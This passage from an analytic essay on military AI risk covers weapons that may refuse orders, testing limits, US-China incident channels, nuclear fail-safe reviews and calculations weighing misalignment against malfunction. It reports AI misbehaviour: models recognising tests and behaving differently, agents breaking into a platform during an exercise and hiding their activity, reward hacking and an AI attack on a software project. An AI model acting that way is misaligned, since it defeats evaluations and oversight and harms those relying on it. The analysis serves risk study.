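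A military could reduce this conflict by letting a system decline to attack but never choose a different action or refuse an order to stop. A misaligned system could then use its discretion only to withhold force. Limiting refusals to narrow grounds, such as legality, would also help, because lawyers could compare each refusal with a written rule.

Withholding force can do harm. An army under attack could lose because its weapons refused to fire, and a nuclear state might worry that rivals would no longer fear its missiles. Stop orders would need strong authentication, since an enemy who forged one could disarm the force. Someone would also need the power to override mistaken refusals. If the commander could do so alone, the refusal would catch honest errors but would not stop a commander bent on a coup. Requiring a second person to agree would bring back the kind of check that commanders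 resist.

### What a clean test result means

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, requires rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic operational testing. The Pentagon has long measured a technology's maturity on a nine-point readiness scale meant mainly for hardware. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system could reach level 7, where a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They note that such a system may need thousands of simulated sorties.

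If a system fails at random at a rate *r*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials, such as those sorties, without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For *r* = 1 in 1,000 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. A system that passes 3,000 trials therefore probably fails less often than 1 time in 1,000, provided the trials resemble the conditions of use. More trials without a failure would lower that limit.

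A model that recognises tests may behave differently in trials than in use. GPT-6 Astra, for example, stated in 89% of its simulated hacking runs that its tool results were fabricated. If a model recognised the same share of 3,000 trials and behaved well for that reason, only 330 of them would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 110. If it recognised all of them, a clean result would give no information about its behaviour in a war, and more trials of the same kind would not help. Testers would not know how many trials the model had recognised, because it can suspect a test without mentioning it.

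Browne and Bailey suggest that a system could be judged aligned if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. This is reasonable for the narrow systems they have in mind, such as image classifiers and route planners, but a misaligned model that recognised the tests could also meet that standard. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends combining testing with controls that limit what the system can affect and with monitoring by both people and AI. The controls are especially useful against such a model because they do not depend on it having behaved honestly in the tests.

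### Telling a rival that it was a mistake

The AI channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 has Cold War precedents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) traces them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow created in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such arrangements are voluntary and easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

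A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal their activity. If the agents had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other.

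In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the term to justify different levels of autonomy.

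A call between governments can stop an accident from growing into a war, but a government that had ordered the attack would also claim it was an accident. The government making the call would be more convincing if it also pulled back forces. After a malfunction, it could switch off the faulty system and promise that the attack would not happen again. It could not safely promise this about a misaligned system that was still running, or about copies of the same model elsewhere in its forces. A call would also be too slow to stop an exchange that machines complete in seconds.

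Formal arms control could limit military AI, but rivals would want to verify compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive, so two governments could agree to ban misaligned weapons and still be unable to check each other's compliance.

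### Fail-safe reviews

A government can examine its own safeguards without waiting for a rival. In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that consider AI. These periodic, independent reviews examine how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test new technology adequately.

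Berghofer finds that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission conducted the first in 1990–92. It had to consider how to prevent unauthorised use and ensure that authorised orders would work. The same tension arises when a machine can refuse. The review led to at least one known change, when the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered the second review, which finished in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says Congress received a briefing on it, though Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that this had not yet happened.

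Reviews have an advantage over tests for misalignment, because a reviewer can assess how much damage a system could do if it pursued the wrong goal without having to show that it does. The assessment would also apply if the system malfunctioned or a hacker took it over. A review of one country's forces is less useful against escalation, which also depends on what another country's forces do.

Reviews by both the United States and China might help. Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Failsafe Reviews* suggests that a Chinese review would somewhat ease American worries about China's lack of transparency, and that Beijing could hold one without seeing it as an American attempt at containment. Under the article's proposal, each state could keep its findings secret. A review with secret findings could still help a state fix its own faults, but its rival would have little reason to feel safer without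 at least knowing that the review had taken place.

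## Whether the argument strengthens the case for misalignment risk

A reviewer of nuclear safeguards can assess how much damage an AI system could do without deciding whether its goal is wrong. Critics could use this fact against the shortest-route claim. If the argument for that claim works for any unreliable system, it only adds the word "misaligned" to older worries about accidents and strategic stability. One can test this objection by replacing "misaligned" with "unreliable" and checking which premises still hold.

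### Replacing the word "misaligned"

The argument's first two premises, about how much militaries will delegate and how few systems will control decisive force, do not depend on misalignment, so they stay the same. The other three change as follows.

| Premise | "Faulty" | "Deceived" | "Obeying a reckless order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Some of the systems will be like this | Stronger: military systems already fail | Plausible: enemies will try, but may not succeed | Plausible: depends on who is in command |
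| 4. Such a system could cause a catastrophe with the access it has | Survives: a leader may believe a false warning | Survives: a leader may believe a faked attack | Survives: the machines only have to work |
| 5. People could not stop it in time | Weaker: a fault does not choose its moment or resist | Slightly weaker: the enemy chooses the moment, but the system does not resist | Survives if nobody below the commander can refuse |

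The word "faulty" makes the third premise a claim about what has already happened rather than a forecast, since Patriot batteries and an intelligence chatbot have both made dangerous errors. But it weakens the fifth premise, because a faulty system leads to catastrophe only if the safeguards happen to be down at the same time or share a weakness, whereas a goal-directed system can look for gaps in them.

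A catastrophe caused by a reckless order requires no technical failure, so solving alignment would not prevent it. Alignment training that made systems more obedient could make it worse.

Malfunction, deception by an adversary, and human misuse can each lead to a major war or a nuclear exchange, so the objection that misalignment is unnecessary is largely right for harm of that size. The objection fails if the argument is about permanent loss of human control, because a broken or deceived system would not resist people trying to remove it, and a commander who used an obedient army to seize power would still be a human in control.

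Stix and colleagues give practical advice that doesn't depend on knowing an AI system's goals. It concerns where people deploy a system, what it can act on and what it has permission to do. They chose these factors because researchers still understand too little about how a system's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. That uncertainty is a good reason to limit delegation, whether the third premise refers to misalignment or ordinary malfunction.

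### Necessary, sufficient and added risk

The test shows that misalignment is not necessary for a military catastrophe. Misalignment could still cause most such catastrophes, just as smoking causes most cases of lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it.

Once a military has delegated enough, misalignment is sufficient for a catastrophe in the loose sense that a misaligned system could start a nuclear exchange without a sensor failure or enemy action. It does not guarantee a catastrophe, because the system might have a goal that war would not serve, or its operators might notice in time. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July 2026, for example, did no real-world harm. The fourth premise is only that such a system *could* cause a catastrophe, which is compatible with a probability of 90% or 1%.

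A ministry with a limited budget mostly needs to know how much misalignment adds to the risk from other causes. Even if a catastrophe can happen without misalignment, and misalignment can cause one on its own, it could account for a tenth of the risk or nine-tenths.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over some period there is a 10% chance that a military's most capable AI systems are misaligned, a 20% chance that the military delegates enough for this to matter, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if both happen. The risk from misalignment is

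0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Suppose also that a serious malfunction is five times as likely, at 50%, but only a fifth as likely to end in catastrophe, at 6%, because it cannot time its errors or hide them. The risk from malfunction is

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Delegation appears in both lines. If its probability doubled, both risks would double and misalignment would still account for half of their sum. In general, if *m* and *f* are the chances of misalignment and malfunction, and *c* and *k* are the chances that each leads to catastrophe after delegation, misalignment's share is

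*mc* / (*mc* + *fk*).

The chance of delegation cancels out of the comparison between misalignment and malfunction. News that armies are automating faster is therefore a reason to worry more about both, but it doesn't change their relative risk. The other inputs do affect that comparison.

| Change to the example | Misalignment | Malfunction | Misalignment's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.6% | 50% |
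| Delegation becomes twice as likely (40%) | 1.2% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Misalignment becomes rare (1%) | 0.06% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Independent sensors halve the danger of a malfunction (3%) | 0.6% | 0.3% | 67% |
| A shared weakness in the safeguards triples it (18%) | 0.6% | 1.8% | 25% |
| AI improves: malfunctions halve (25%), and misaligned systems become twice as dangerous (60%) | 1.2% | 0.3% | 80% |

The last row gives the strongest support to people who fear misalignment. If both its trends continue and nothing else changes, misalignment will become the dominant risk, even though it starts level with ordinary malfunction. But misalignment could also become less likely. CNAS describes models from 2025 that were especially prone to reward hacking, followed by more capable releases from OpenAI and Anthropic that misbehaved less. It concludes that developers' remedies have sometimes kept pace with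 the problem and sometimes lagged.

The calculation also assumes that giving a system more authority doesn't change the chance of misalignment. Granting authority doesn't in itself alter a model's goals, but CNAS suggests that misalignment may be more likely in national security work. War produces situations unlike anything in training, which are more likely to expose a hidden difference between the intended goal and the learned one. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, while military work can require deception and force. The many stories about military AI turning on its operators might also influence a model trained on them.

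If these effects doubled the chance of misalignment to 20%, its risk would rise to 1.2% and its share to 67%. Military automation would then be a reason to expect more misalignment, which the shortest-route claim otherwise lacks. For now this is a plausible conjecture, and CNAS itself notes that research into whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave is limited.

### When one catastrophe has two causes

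Adding the two risks gives 1.2%, but this counts some catastrophes twice. Suppose a third of each risk comes from the same events, which involve both a misaligned system and a malfunction. The total risk is then 1.0%, made up of 0.4% from misalignment alone, 0.4% from malfunction alone and 0.2% from the two together. Misalignment and malfunction are each involved in 60% of the total risk.

The share of the risk a ministry could remove by preventing misalignment depends on how the causes combine. Take a case where misalignment alone accounts for 40% of the risk, malfunction alone for 40%, and a mix of the two for 20%. If the mixed catastrophes need both causes, as when an accidental war gives a misaligned system the chance to take power, preventing either cause removes 60% of the risk. If either cause would have been enough by itself, preventing misalignment removes only 40%. Two analysts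 could therefore agree on every probability and still report different shares for misalignment.

They might also sort the same event differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews how researchers classify the largest AI risks and finds their categories "fairly subjective". For example, some lists have a separate category for mistakes, while others have one for organisational failures, which would include many military accidents.

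### How experts divide the risk

Few real estimates exist to replace invented ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe into four components and reports finding no expert estimates of any of them. Surveys have included related questions.

In an early survey, from August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance considered how an existential catastrophe would have come about if AI had caused one. Three of the five scenarios involved AI systems pursuing goals that people did not want. In the first, a single hostile superintelligence took over. In the second, many influence-seeking systems failed together, as in the cascade Paul Christiano described. In the third, systems pursued easily measured goals until people lost influence over the future. The fourth scenario was a war between humans that AI had made worse, and the fifth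 was deliberate misuse.

The median estimates for the five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total. Respondents disagreed a great deal, and every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. The median respondent's confidence in these answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

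This survey is now mainly of historical interest, and its categories separate outcomes that the shortest-route claim groups together. A takeover by a misaligned system using an army would fall under misalignment, while a war that began with a false alarm would fall under war if people gave the orders to fire. The results therefore cannot show how much military delegation contributes to either category.

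The largest newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), separates the causes better. In late 2025, 272 experts answered its questions in three rounds and saw one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as damage to democracy. In the table, "mitigations" means practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

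| Risk | Current practices continue | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

On these figures, misalignment is a serious risk but not the dominant one. The list has a separate entry for systems that perform unreliably, which is close to pure malfunction. A military accident is still hard to place, because the weapons category covers people using AI deliberately, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures. Saeri and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, so the percentages can't be added together. The absolute numbers are also probably high, because experts rated only the risks they claimed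 to know about, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. The median estimate was much higher, 62% by 2050, for a smaller AI-related event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure as the likely sources of such an event, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The Minab strike would qualify if investigators established that AI had caused the deaths.

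The same forecasters also had trouble separating overlapping causes. With rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. People who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. A nuclear war in which both sides had used AI to plan their strikes could count as an AI catastrophe or as a nuclear one.

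*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, the people most likely to see military AI up close, between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government. They ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the greatest military risk, and the nuclear outcome they feared most was accidental. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 42 experts on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction answered further questions. When they chose their top three nuclear risks, 62% included wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations and 62% included automation bias under time pressure, neither of which requires a system with a goal.

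Still, the median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. In its summary, the institute appears to have misreported this median as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. The survey closed before the companies disclosed that summer's hacking incidents, so the same people might give higher figures now.

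The practitioners were ranking nuclear dangers and the 2020 researchers were explaining an existential catastrophe, so their answers conflict less than they seem to. But some experts do disagree about the basic picture. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI. The respondent blamed slower harms to society, including autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the same survey found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The first camp would presumably attribute most military risk to malfunction and escalation, whatever the pace of automation.

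### What the claim adds

The shortest-route claim is strongest as an answer to a common objection. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that many scenarios of catastrophic misalignment assume AI that at least matches humans in every domain. A sceptic can reply that such AI may never exist, or that it would have no way to gain power over the physical world. The military route needs neither superintelligence nor a seizure of power, because a government supplies the weapons and the authority. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that quite limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

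The claim also includes an account of how the harm would happen. Dubber and Lazar complain that AI safety researchers seldom explain how a misaligned superintelligence would cause large-scale damage in pursuit of its goal. They think this vagueness encourages governments to wait for clearer signs before acting. An official warned that a retaliatory cyber agent might attack the wrong country's power grid at least knows which programme to inspect.

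The illustrative figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that a misaligned system without military authority has only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, because it must first acquire the means. If no military ever delegated anything important, the risk from misalignment would be 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%. With a 20% chance of delegation, it is

0.10 × (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.0076, or about 0.8%.

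Delegation has nearly quadrupled the risk without making misalignment more likely. Someone who thinks AI could never seize power by itself would replace the 2% with zero, and the military route would then account for all of the risk.

This advantage shrinks if very capable AI arrives soon, because the objection it answers becomes weaker. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 63% of respondents expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032.

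### What it leaves unproved

The strongest objection to the claim is that it provides no evidence that any system will be misaligned. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. The Minab strike and the Patriot shootdowns support the premises about delegation and human control, but none of these incidents involved a system with an unintended goal.

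Examples of ordinary malfunction can still make the case for misalignment risk seem more convincing. Someone who has just read about false alarms and friendly fire will find a military AI catastrophe easy to imagine, and may then attribute to misalignment a danger that malfunction made plausible. Even Dubber and Lazar's case for rogue cyber agents draws on examples that don't involve misalignment. They cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms of a few hundred kilobytes each that spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage. The worms are good evidence that harmful code can travel far, but they had no adaptive logic, let alone goals of their own.

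Evidence of misalignment has to come from how AI systems behave. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are the most relevant evidence so far. They would be just as worrying if no army used AI, and they would justify raising the 10% in the example. A new contract to put AI in a command centre would not justify raising it, because armies would sign such contracts whether or not the models had hidden goals.

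People's existing beliefs about AI therefore strongly affect how much the shortest-route claim should worry them. With the example's other figures, a person who puts the chance of misalignment at 50% should put the risk from the military route at 3%. A person who puts the chance of misalignment at 1 in 1,000 should put the risk at 0.006%, and could accept all the argument's claims about armies without changing that estimate.
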